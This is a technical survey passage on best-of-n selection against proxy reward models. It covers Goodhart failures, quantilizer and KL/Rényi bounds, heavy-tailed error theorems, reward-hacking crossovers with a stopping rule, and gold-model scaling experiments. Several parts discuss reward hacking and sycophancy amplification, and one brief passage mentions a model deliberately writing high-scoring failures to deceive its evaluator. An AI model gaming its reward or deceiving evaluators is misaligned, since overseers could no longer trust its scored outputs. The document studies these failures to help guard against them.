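With a base probability of 0.1% and n = 1,000, the average number of failures per pool is 1, and selection returns one 63% of the time. The argument therefore protects against failures when np is much less than 1, but gives almost no protection when np is greater than 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, in which a bad output has the highest proxy score and a base probability of 2%. Because the bad output is rare, the proxy is positively correlated with quality under the generator, but best-of-64 selection would return the bad output 73% of the time.

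### Where the argument is weak

Failures that are each rare can be common in total. Suppose a reward model overrates 10,000 different tricks, each with a base probability of one in 100,000. If no answer contains two of them, then 10% of answers contain a trick. The best of 64 contains any particular trick at most 0.064% of the time, but it contains some trick 99.9% of the time if the reward model ranks every answer with a trick above every answer without one. So it isn't enough to show that each known failure is rare, because the p in the argument has to be the probability that an answer contains any failure, including ones that nobody has thought of.

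Most broad failures also occur below the top of the ranking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper about models that tell users what they want to hear, proves that best-of-n amplifies a behaviour when it is over-represented among the highest-scoring outputs. The exact condition is that the average of uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the score quantile, is higher for outputs with the behaviour than for those without it. Suppose 10% of answers are flattering, but half of those in the top tenth by score are. If flattery is evenly spread within the top tenth and within the rest, the chance that the selected answer is flattering is 21% for the best of 4, 42% for the best of 16, and 50% for the best of 64. Selection here makes an already common behaviour more common, rather than reaching a strange region at the far end of the tail.

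The limit on the expected cost of best-of-n is n times the generator's own expected cost, so it can be high even when harmful answers are very rare. If one answer in a billion does $10 trillion of damage and the rest do none, the expected damage is $10,000 per answer, and the limit for best-of-64 is $640,000. An ordinary test of the generator would almost certainly find no damage. If the costs have such a heavy tail that their average is infinite, the bound gives no limit.

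Harmful outputs may also not show up in a generator's average, because beneficial outputs can offset them. Suppose 1% of outputs have a true value of 1,000, another 1% have −1,000, and the rest have 0, so the average is 0. If the proxy ranks the harmful outputs first and the beneficial ones last, the best of 64 has an average true value of −474. Carey proves that if the hidden part of the true value has no limit in either direction, every rule except exact imitation of the base distribution can do arbitrarily badly. If only the possible harm has a limit, either imitation or full optimization gives the best guarantee, and quantilizers with q strictly between 0 and 1 never do.

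Neither limit helps much when the generator already fails often. Wahi also gives the five-output generator a second proxy, which overrates output a, which is worthless and the most common. Selection at most doubles the probability of a, but best-of-4 selection returns it 94% of the time, and the average true value falls from 0.31 to 0.05. The KL divergence stays below 0.69 nats throughout.

Earlier training on the same proxy can also make high-scoring failures common in the generator's output, and a model that is trying to deceive its evaluator could write them on purpose. In either case, most pools may contain such a failure. MIRI's summary likewise warns that a quantilizer's safety depends strongly on the choice of base distribution.

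**Repeated decisions.** When a system makes several selections in a row, the limits on each selection multiply together, as they do in block-by-block selection. Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Kosoy extends quantilization to multi-step tasks and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy in a reasonable time.

### Limiting the ratio or penalizing the average

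Reinforcement learning often uses a penalty on the KL divergence to keep a model close to the generator. This is a weaker constraint than a limit on the density ratio, because KL divergence averages the log of that ratio and can stay low even when the ratio is huge for one rare class of outputs. Best-of-64 selection returns a one-in-a-billion failure at most 64 times in a billion, but a distribution with the same KL divergence from the generator, 3.17 nats, could return it 17.6% of the time.

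Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, compare the two constraints through the Rényi divergence. It has an adjustable order α, and higher orders give more weight to large density ratios. As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. For best-of-n the divergence of order α is at most

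(1/(α − 1)) · ln(nᵅ/(α(n − 1) + 1)).

With n = 64, this gives 3.17 nats at order 1, 3.47 at order 2, and ln 64 ≈ 4.16 as the order goes to infinity. All three values are finite whatever the distribution of the proxy's scores.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't bound the average score when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of scoring above s is 1/s². Moving a small probability w to outputs above s adds less than 2w ln s nats of KL divergence and raises the average score by at least about ws. With a limit of 0.1 nats and s = 1 million, w can be 0.0036, which raises the average score by about 3,600. A larger s raises it further, without limit. For normal scores the KL divergence grows roughly as ws²/2, so the gain possible under the same limit shrinks as s rises. Zhang and colleagues, following Kwa and colleagues, call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart. They show that best-of-n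 avoids this unlimited growth at a fixed n when the tail falls off as e^(−s^θ) for some positive θ, because the score gain then grows at most as (ln n)^(1/θ).

The difference comes from the shape of the best possible distribution under each constraint. Under a KL penalty, the optimizer multiplies each output's probability by e^(score/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the result. Under a Rényi limit of order α, it drops every output below a threshold t and multiplies the probabilities of the others by (score − t)^(1/(α − 1)). As α grows, the exponent approaches 0, so the factors for all outputs above the threshold approach the same value and the optimizer approaches a quantilizer.

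A KL limit gives some protection when the proxy's errors have a limited range. Wahi shows that if errors lie within a range of width M, moving the distribution by d nats changes the average error by at most M√(d/2). For best-of-4 this bound is 0.56M. From n = 20 it exceeds M, the most the average could change, so it adds no information. KL also doesn't measure whether selection favors outputs the proxy overrates. With three equally likely outputs and a proxy that overrates only the second, raising the first to 70% moves the distribution by 0.28 nats and reduces the average error, while raising the second to 40% moves it by only 0.013 nats and increases the average error.

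### One adversarial sentence among a million

In a web forum debate about this comparison, one alignment researcher argued that training with a KL penalty, which multiplies each probability by e^(score/λ), doesn't in general cause worse Goodhart problems than best-of-n selection. Another replied that this is right only if the proxy has no huge upward errors. Their example has a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. Picking at random among sentences that score above 99 produces the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times.

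If all the sentences are equally likely, best-of-100 returns the adversarial sentence just as rarely and averages about 99 otherwise. No value of λ does as well. At λ = 10,000 the adversarial sentence gets 2.1% of the probability, while the ordinary sentences average 50.08, hardly better than the 50 they average without optimization. At λ = 5,000 the adversarial sentence gets 99.8% of the probability.

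The size of the error causes the failure, and best-of-n ignores that size because it uses only the ranking of scores. If the developer caps all scores at 100, then under a KL penalty with λ = 1, ordinary sentences score 99 on average and the adversarial sentence has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing, the same chance as under best-of-100.

The first researcher replied that nobody can tell which method does worse at a given proxy score without knowing how the score relates to the true value. Another example supports this. Suppose 99.9% of outputs are good and score 1, while 0.1% are bad and score 1.01. Best-of-1,000 returns a bad output 63% of the time, because it selects the highest-scoring output however small its lead. With λ = 1, the KL penalty raises the share of bad outputs only from 0.1% to 0.101%.

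One researcher also suggested that training might break a correlation that selection preserves, but was unsure what kind of change training makes in practice. Suppose the proxy score and the true value are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Of 1,000 draws, the one with the highest proxy score averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 1.62 on true value. Training could reach the same proxy score with no gain in true value.

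Another participant noted that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences more than 30 nats from the generator. Matching that by selection would take about e³⁰ (roughly 10¹³) draws, far more than anyone would make for one answer. The participant also doubted that the best of 10¹³ draws would be safe.

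## Predicting whether more draws raise or lower true value

The bounds above limit the damage selection can do, but someone choosing between 16 and 64 draws also needs to know which gives the better output on average. That depends on how true value changes from the bottom to the top of the proxy's ranking.

Let Q(u) be the average true value of outputs at score quantile u. The winner's quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true value of the best of n is

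V(n) = ∫ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Gui and colleagues use this formula, which they credit to earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues, to work out when a *downturn* can happen. In a downturn, true value falls as n grows, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

Suppose an output's true value equals its score quantile, except that outputs in the top 1% are worth nothing. The integral then gives V(n) = 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ · n/(n+1).

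| n | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 |

Pool sizes of 9 and 10 tie for best. At those sizes the winner's mean quantile is about 0.9, so another draw adds little value through better outputs but raises the chance of a worthless winner by almost a percentage point.

An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner. It lifts the winner from below quantile u to above it with probability uⁿ(1 − u), because all n earlier draws must fall below u and the new one above. The gain from one more draw is therefore

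V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

which adds up the rises and falls of Q, each weighted by the chance that the new draw carries the winner across it. The weight is greatest at u = n/(n+1), or about 1 − 1/n. For the 65th draw, more than 99% of the weight lies above quantile 0.9, so what Q does among ordinary outputs hardly matters.

Gui and colleagues prove from this formula that V(n) never has more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, more draws never lower the expected true value. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) also has at most one peak, and once an extra draw lowers the expected true value, no later draw raises it, because a larger n moves weight away from the rising part of Q and towards the falling part. Q averaged over a benchmark can turn several times if the curves for easy questions peak early and those for hard questions peak late.

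### Jointly normal scores and values

In the most favourable standard case, the proxy score and true value are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If both are measured in standard deviations from the generator's mean, an output with score s has an average true value of ρs, so V(n) is ρ times the expected maximum score among n draws. With ρ = 0.6 and n = 100, the selected output has an average score of 2.51 and an average true value of 0.6 × 2.51 = 1.5. With n = 10,000, the average true value is 2.3. Reaching an average true value of 2.51 takes about 40,000 draws with this proxy, compared with 100 with a perfect one.

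Nothing worse than regressional Goodhart happens here, because Q rises all the way to the top. Q does so because of joint normality, and a high correlation alone wouldn't guarantee it. In the example with the worthless top 1%, true value and score quantile have a correlation of 0.94, but the best of 1,000 draws is still worth nothing.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, studied what happens when the error isn't normal. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, then keep only outputs that score at least t and let t grow without limit. A threshold that one output in n passes selects about as strongly as best-of-n.

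An output worth 3 needs an error of 7 to pass a threshold of 10, and an output worth 0 needs an error of 10. If errors are standard normal, an error above 7 is about 170 billion times likelier than one above 10, so passing is overwhelming evidence for the better output. If errors follow the earlier Pareto distribution, with tail 1/x², the better output is only twice as likely to pass. Under that distribution, passing becomes weaker evidence of true value as the threshold rises, and at a threshold of 1,000 the better output is only 0.6% more likely to pass.

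Thomas and Kwa turn this into a theorem with two conditions. First, the error X must be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, almost always only one of them is large. In the Pareto case, one error exceeds 100 with probability 1 in 10,000, while two errors both exceed 50 with probability 1 in 6 million. Second, the tail of V must be lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor, meaning that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches 0 for some p above 1. The average true value of the selected outputs then approaches the generator's average as t grows, so very strong selection gains almost nothing.

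The proof splits the values of V into four ranges. For ordinary values, the tail of X is so flat that passing the threshold barely changes their proportions. Very low values are too rare to matter. Moderately high values pass the threshold only if X is also large, and both being large is unlikely for the reason just given. The second condition makes values near t rarer than errors of that size.

The opposite result requires an error whose tail thins fast enough that P(X > t+1)/P(X > t) approaches 0. Normal errors qualify, but exponential ones don't, since their ratio stays at 1/e. With such an error, if V has a finite average and no upper limit, the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit.

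Error that is independent of true value can cancel the benefit of selection, but it can't make selection worse than a single draw on average. For any fixed error, an output with a higher true value gets a higher score and is more likely to be selected. In this model, a "catastrophic" outcome means only that the selected outputs are no better than the generator's average.

That guarantee no longer holds when the error depends on the true value. Thomas and Kwa construct a proxy that is right on average at every level of true value, but its errors on very bad outputs are enormous and equally likely to be positive or negative. Nearly all extremely high scores then belong to very bad outputs with positive errors, so strong selection is worse than none.

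*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a milder example. True value is standard normal. The score has a normal error with variance 4 for outputs whose true value is within one standard deviation of the mean, and no error for the rest. This proxy is strictly more accurate than one with the same error on every output. With that error on every output, though, average true value would keep rising at a fifth of the rate of the score. Here it levels off, because almost every very high score comes from an ordinary output with a lucky error. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the ordinary outputs with true values near 1 need the least luck to reach a high score.

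### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso also scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat as well. The Pythia-based scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether that tail was light or heavy by their definition.

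Since random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for high-scoring texts directly, using an attack method that improves a text token by token. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Llama's log-probability for that text was −1,340 nats, or a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸², so best-of-n would practically never draw it. A model that wrote it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from Llama in KL divergence and would raise its average score by about 0.02.

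Kwa and colleagues take this as evidence that these reward models have light-tailed errors, though they note that light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. For best-of-n, the conclusion also depends, as growth rates do, on the units of a reward model's scores, which are largely arbitrary.

The measurements also conflict with earlier OpenAI experiments, in which optimizing against small reward models did lower true value. The theorems would rule that out if errors were light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent, because the outputs with the largest errors may have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

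### Three outcomes when true value has a ceiling

Many true values have an upper limit, as when an answer is either correct or incorrect. Gui and colleagues study this case, again with an error independent of the true value, and find that the far tail of the error determines the true value that selection approaches as the number of draws grows.

Take answers worth 1 if correct and 0 if not, half of them correct. An incorrect answer needs an error of s to reach a score of s, and a correct one needs only s − 1. The log of the odds that an answer scoring s is correct is therefore

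ln f(s − 1) − ln f(s),

where f is the density of the error. It measures how much likelihood the last unit of error costs. For a standard normal error it equals s − 1/2, which grows without limit, so a very high score almost guarantees a correct answer. For a Laplace error (two exponential distributions back to back) with scale 1, it equals 1 at every score above 1, so the odds stay at e to 1 however high the score. For Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a heavy tail, the cost shrinks towards 0, and a very high score gives no information.

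The table shows how often the best of n is correct under each error distribution. The last column uses Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom set how heavy the tail is.

| n | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| 100 | 94% | 73% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 73% | 54% |

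When the error in the selection score is normal, the average true value of the selected draw keeps rising with n, though slowly. Going from 100 to 10,000 draws removes about three quarters of the remaining failures. With Laplace error, the average true value levels off almost at once. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the generator's average, so if any pool size beats a single draw, some finite n is best.

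The same three outcomes hold when the generator's true values R are bounded. Under normal error, V(n) approaches the highest true value. Under Laplace error with scale b, it approaches the average of R weighted by e^(R/b). Under heavy-tailed error, it approaches the unweighted average of R.

For the same half-correct generator with t-distributed errors, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and between 22 and 24 with 5. Tripling the size of the errors leaves the best n about the same and mainly lowers the peak in true value. So the weight of the tail determines the n at which true value starts to fall, and the overall accuracy of the proxy determines how much selection raises it before then.

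They also show that if the log of an independent error's density never curves upwards, as with the normal and Laplace distributions, Q never falls, whatever the generator. For every other shape of independent error, there is a generator with just two levels of true value for which Q falls somewhere.

### When poor outputs have the noisiest scores

All three outcomes assume that the proxy is equally noisy for good and bad outputs. Suppose instead that good outputs are worth 1, bad outputs are worth 0, and the proxy's errors are normal, with standard deviation 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad ones. A score of 6 is then 5 standard deviations above the mean for a good output but only 3 for a bad one. If the generator produces both equally often, an output that scores 6 is about 1,500 times more likely to be bad than good.

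Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is normal at every level of true value but its standard deviation σ varies, the highest scores come from the level with the largest σ. The log-likelihood of a score s contains the term −s²/2σ², while the true value affects only terms that grow at most linearly in s, so σ dominates at large s. If outputs at the noisiest level are worse than the generator's average, selection with enough draws does worse than picking at random.

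They give the example of a proxy whose error is proportional to the true value, so each score is the true value times a random factor centred on 1. If the worst possible output lies further from zero than the best one, best-of-n converges on the worst output. Such a proxy can still do fairly well in an ordinary test. In their simulations, true value fell as n grew even with a proxy that ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

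### Correct and incorrect answers compete in the tail

Yano and colleagues develop the same idea for problems with checkable answers, where selection succeeds if the best-scoring correct answer outscores the best-scoring incorrect one, as described earlier. They also have data on how noisy the correct and incorrect groups are.

With two draws, the proxy affects correctness only if one answer is correct and the other is not. The second draw therefore helps if correct answers outscore incorrect ones in more than half of such pairs. If the scores are normally distributed, this happens when correct answers have the higher mean score.

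When n is large, the highest of n normal scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is near μ + σ√(2 ln n). If we compare two groups, the difference between their means stays fixed as n grows, but the difference between their standard deviations is multiplied by √(2 ln n). The group with the larger standard deviation therefore eventually has the higher top score, even if its mean is far lower. If the standard deviations are equal, the group with the higher mean has the higher top score.

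| | Correct answers have the larger spread | Incorrect answers have the larger spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Incorrect answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards 0% |

The argument also covers non-normal scores, through the three extreme-value types described earlier. With heavy-tailed scores, the group whose tail falls off more slowly wins, and if scores have a shared ceiling, the group with more scores near it wins.

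Yano and colleagues call the upper right case reward hacking, and they estimate where it turns by setting the two highest scores equal:

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n),

where c stands for correct and w for incorrect. Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

For a mean gap of 1, n* is about 260 when the spread gap is 0.3, about 270,000 when it is 0.2, and about 5 × 10²¹ when it is 0.1. Because n* grows exponentially with the square of the ratio of the mean gap to the spread gap, a modest error in measuring the spreads can change n* by several orders of magnitude.

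Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order estimate of the crossover, not the exact best n. The two agreed well in their simulations with normal scores, but they can also be far apart. For example, if half of the answers are correct, and scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3 for incorrect ones, the formula gives an n* of 260.

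| n | Chance that the selected answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 16 | 71% |
| 260 | 64% |
| 2,600 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 27% |

Accuracy peaks near 16 draws. Answers that score about 2.4 are the most likely to be correct, and above that, higher scores are weaker evidence of correctness. The two groups' highest scores don't become equal on average until about 2,600 draws, because √(2 ln n) overstates the normal maximum. By then, selection has lost nearly all the accuracy it gained. In this example, someone who used n* as a target would take about 16 times the best number of draws.

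When correct answers have a larger spread (σc) than wrong ones (σw), the failure rate falls roughly as n to the power −((σc/σw)² − 1), apart from factors that change more slowly, one of which depends on the gap in means. If σc is 10% larger than σw, the exponent is −0.21, so this term reduces failures only 1.6-fold when the number of draws increases tenfold.

### Evidence from real scores

To test this, Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had published, covering 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generator. In all 18 combinations of reward model, generator and benchmark that they summarize, correct answers had the higher average score, and in 16 of them incorrect answers had the larger variance. On single problems, 71% of cases had both features, which together lead true value to fall eventually as draws are added.

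Accuracy over the whole collection still kept rising. With one of the Skywork reward models, it rose from 33.5% at 32 draws to 39.5% at 8,192, and it rose by less with three other reward models. Some crossovers must lie beyond 8,192 draws. The variance can also mislead, because very low scores, which selection never picks, can make a group's variance large. For Llama 3 8B on school-level word problems, the average figures for the reward model RAMO give an n* of about 22. But the incorrect answers' scores there have the short upper tail noted earlier, so the normal formula overstates the danger that more draws will lower accuracy.

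In the cases with reward hacking, the same Skywork model's accuracy fell from 15.7% at 32 draws to 4.9% at 8,192.

A stopping rule based on this theory works without knowing which answers are correct. After each draw, it fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores so far, treating the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. If the lower curve has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of draws so far, the system stops and returns the best answer so far.

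With the Skywork model, the rule used 28% fewer draws at a planned budget of 8,192. Overall accuracy hardly changed (39.4% against 39.5%), but accuracy on the subset with reward hacking rose from 4.9% to 8.6%. With the reward model RB2, the rule used 32% fewer draws and raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. Yano and colleagues also compared it with five versions of an earlier stopping rule at equal numbers of draws. The results were about level at small budgets, but the new rule did better at larger ones. At 1,024 draws it reached 33.9%, against at most 32.2% for the earlier rule.

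The rule confuses correct and incorrect answers when the incorrect ones have the higher mean, which happened in 11% of cases. This does harm only if the correct answers also have the larger spread, because more draws would then eventually have helped. That was true in 1.4% of cases. Applying the rule only when the two means differ by at least 1 would cut this to 0.4%, but would also reduce the share of cases where the rule can be applied from 71% to 57%. These results assume that two normal curves describe the scores well and that each answer is either right or wrong.

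### Defects that a test pool can't show

The stopping rule, like the fitted tails in Kwa and colleagues' measurements, extrapolates from scores already seen. Gui and colleagues prove a limit on what such evidence can establish. Suppose two proxies have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores. The winner lands there with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, so their expected true values can differ by at most

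(highest true value − lowest true value) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ),

which is at most nδ times the range of true values. Like any rare class of outputs, a defect there stays nearly invisible until n is close to 1/δ.

A small effect can still matter for choosing n. In the opening example, the worthless top 1% made true value peak earlier, at about 10 draws, because the gains from better outputs had nearly run out by then. But a test that measures true value to within a few percent would miss a defect much rarer than 1/n.

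No test at a given pool size guarantees anything about larger pools. For any tested size K and any test precision, Gui and colleagues construct a second curve of true value that nearly matches the first at every n up to K and then returns to the generator's average. An ordinary defect can cause this. Suppose errors are normal, except that one score in a million has a heavy-tailed error. Up to n = 1,000, the expected true value differs from the purely normal case by at most 0.1% of its range. As n grows without limit, the selected output's true value would approach the maximum if all errors were normal, but with the rare heavy-tailed errors it returns to the generator's average. Halving the rate of those errors only doubles the range of n over which the difference would go unnoticed.

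The same limit applies to the evidence for light tails. By the rule of three, 16,000 Llama texts can't rule out a separate, mis-scored class that makes up less than about 1 in 5,000 of the model's texts. Testing more prompts doesn't remove this limit, for the same reason as in Singh and Singh's result on coverage. A developer who wants to use the best of 10,000 needs checked pools of that size, or an independent reason to think the top 0.01% of scores are reliable.

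## Measuring where more draws stop helping

Anyone with checked pools can measure V(n), the expected true value of the best of n, without a theory of the proxy's errors. An appendix to *WebGPT* derives an estimator that gets the whole curve from one large pool per prompt, and OpenAI also explains it in its post on the mathematics of best-of-n. This estimator wastes fewer draws than running the selection many times at each n and averaging the winners' true values, because each of those runs at n = 64 uses up 64 outputs and a measurement at n = 32 needs fresh ones.

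### Weighting each output by its rank

Draw K outputs for a prompt, where K is at least the largest n of interest. Score them with the proxy, sort them from lowest (rank 1) to highest (rank K), and find the true value of each. Now consider every possible group of n outputs from the K. The output at rank i wins a group if it belongs to the group and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, this output wins C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(K, n) groups. Its weight is therefore

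C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n),

and the estimate of V(n) is the weighted sum of the true values. Each group is a fair pool of n independent draws, so the estimate is correct on average.

Suppose K is 5 and n is 2. The five answers form ten pairs, and the answer at rank i wins i − 1 of them.

| Rank by proxy score | True value | Pairs won | Weight for n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
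| 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 |

The estimate for n = 2 is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.56. Only the weights change for other n, and the same five labels give 0.50 for n = 1, 0.51 for n = 3, 0.42 for n = 4 and 0.30 for n = 5. True value peaks at two draws because the answer with the highest proxy score has a true value of only 0.3, and larger groups usually contain it.

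A real measurement repeats this for many prompts and averages the curves. Outputs with tied scores each get the average true value of their group, which is the expected result of breaking ties at random.

### How many labels support each point

The highest-ranked output always has weight n/K, so the estimate depends on fewer outputs as n grows. With K = 256 and n = 64, the top output has 25% of the weight, the next has 19%, and the top ten together have 95%. The result is about as noisy as a plain average of seven labels. Splitting the 256 outputs into four separate pools of 64 would average four winners' labels, so the estimator is only modestly better at any one n. It saves far more labels by reusing the same ones for every n.

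The weights also show which outputs to label when labels are expensive. To estimate only how well the best of 64 does, a developer can score all 256 outputs with the proxy and label the top ten. If true values lie between 0 and 1, ignoring the rest shifts the estimate by at most 0.05.

At n = K, each prompt contributes a single output. With 500 prompts and answers graded right or wrong, the standard error there can be as large as 2.2 percentage points, so a one-point drop at the end of the curve could easily be noise.

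The highest point of a noisy curve is partly there by luck, so the drop from that point to the end looks bigger than it is. To correct for this, one can widen the error bars to account for the choice of peak, or choose the peak on some prompts and measure the drop on others. Either way, the calculation should resample whole prompts, because outputs for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

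### WebGPT's curve

WebGPT used a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, to judge the answers that the first reward model had picked. The second model's scores stood in for true value because asking people to compare answers at every n would have cost too much. Its predictions matched human preferences up to n = 64.

For the largest version of WebGPT, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the version trained by reinforcement learning to that single-answer baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over selection alone. Among the reasons the researchers suggested for the gap was that selection let the system visit many more websites and judge what it found with hindsight. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers by models that had not been trained against it, with or without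 selection, which may have made it harder for selection to exploit than for reinforcement learning.

They expected the second reward model to overestimate human preference at large enough n, because the two reward models would share some errors.

### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and defined its score as the true value. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. The generator had 1.2 billion parameters, and all the models belonged to the GPT-3 family.

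The gold score of the best of n, measured from the generator's average, followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1 for large n, as an earlier section showed, so d grows very slowly. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the generator's average at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence.

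The return takes an enormous number of draws. For a proxy whose peak is at n = 64, the formula gives these shares of the maximum gain:

| n | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| 4 | 69% |
| 16 | 94% |
| 64 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 87% |
| 60,000 | 40% |
| 890,000 | 0% |

In this example, a developer who takes 15 times the number of draws at which the gain peaks would lose an eighth of the gain, and one who takes a quarter of that number would lose 6%.

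Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula held. The formula falls without limit, so it can't hold forever if true value has a lowest possible level.

They attributed a low α to regressional Goodhart. Independent normal errors alone can't make true value fall, so they attributed the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart. Their example is a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The curves alone don't establish this explanation, because a proxy that is noisier on poor answers, as in the previous section, would also produce a peak and a fall.

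Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their curves fell later and less steeply. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed a different formula, d(α − β ln d), and used far more KL divergence to reach its peak and to pass it. OpenAI's figure of about 60,000 draws to match the 10 nats of reinforcement learning therefore equates the two methods on distance from the generator but not on results, because best-of-n is much further along its curve at the same distance. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

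### Larger pools and stronger models

The 2022 models are small and weak by current standards. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and used the rank-weighted estimator to compute the curve up to n = 8,192.

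They mainly studied how the peak gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gain grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation between ten trained models and a straight line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Both fit far better than growth in proportion to M (57.1%) or √M (80.3%). A similar pattern held after they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

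A simple model explains why the square root of a logarithm appears again. Suppose true values are normally distributed, and comparisons carry information only about the answers they include. M comparisons include at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to any one prompt. Even an ideal use of the data can then at best find the best of about 2pM answers, which limits the gain to √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations. With M = 300,000 and p = 1%, the limit is 4.17 standard deviations, however many outputs the selector draws. Ten times as much data raises it only to 4.69.

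Aouad and colleagues used the same 128 prompts to choose the best n and to measure the gain at that n, so their peak gains are probably a little too high.

These pools are as large as those in which Yano and colleagues found accuracy still rising at 8,192 draws for some reward models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists curves in which true value falls at first and rises later, so a developer who stops testing at a small n could give up on selection too early.

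### Testing where curves turn

Gui and colleagues looked for downturns in simulations, in mathematics and in a public collection of reward-model scores. They counted a downturn only if the whole 95% interval for the drop from the best n to the largest n was above zero, after adjusting for their choice of the best n.

The simulations crossed nine kinds of error, six levels of correlation between proxy and true value, and three distributions of true value, giving 162 combinations, each with 20,000 simulated pools of 512. In the main set of 54, where true values were spread evenly over a fixed range, the four heaviest-tailed kinds of error produced downturns at every level of correlation, which accounts for all 24 combinations that had them. Normal and Laplace errors never produced a downturn.

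A more accurate proxy delayed the downturn and made it smaller. With the heaviest-tailed error and a correlation of 0.5, true value peaked at n = 12 and then fell by 0.50 standard deviations by n = 512. At a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at n = 32 and fell by 0.30. When the error followed a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which has a much milder heavy tail, true value was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

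For the mathematics test, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH and 1,319 from GSM8K, and four reward models scored every answer. When the reward models' input included the question as well as the answer, the measured curve peaked before n = 256 in seven of the eight combinations of benchmark and reward model. But the drops after the peak were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

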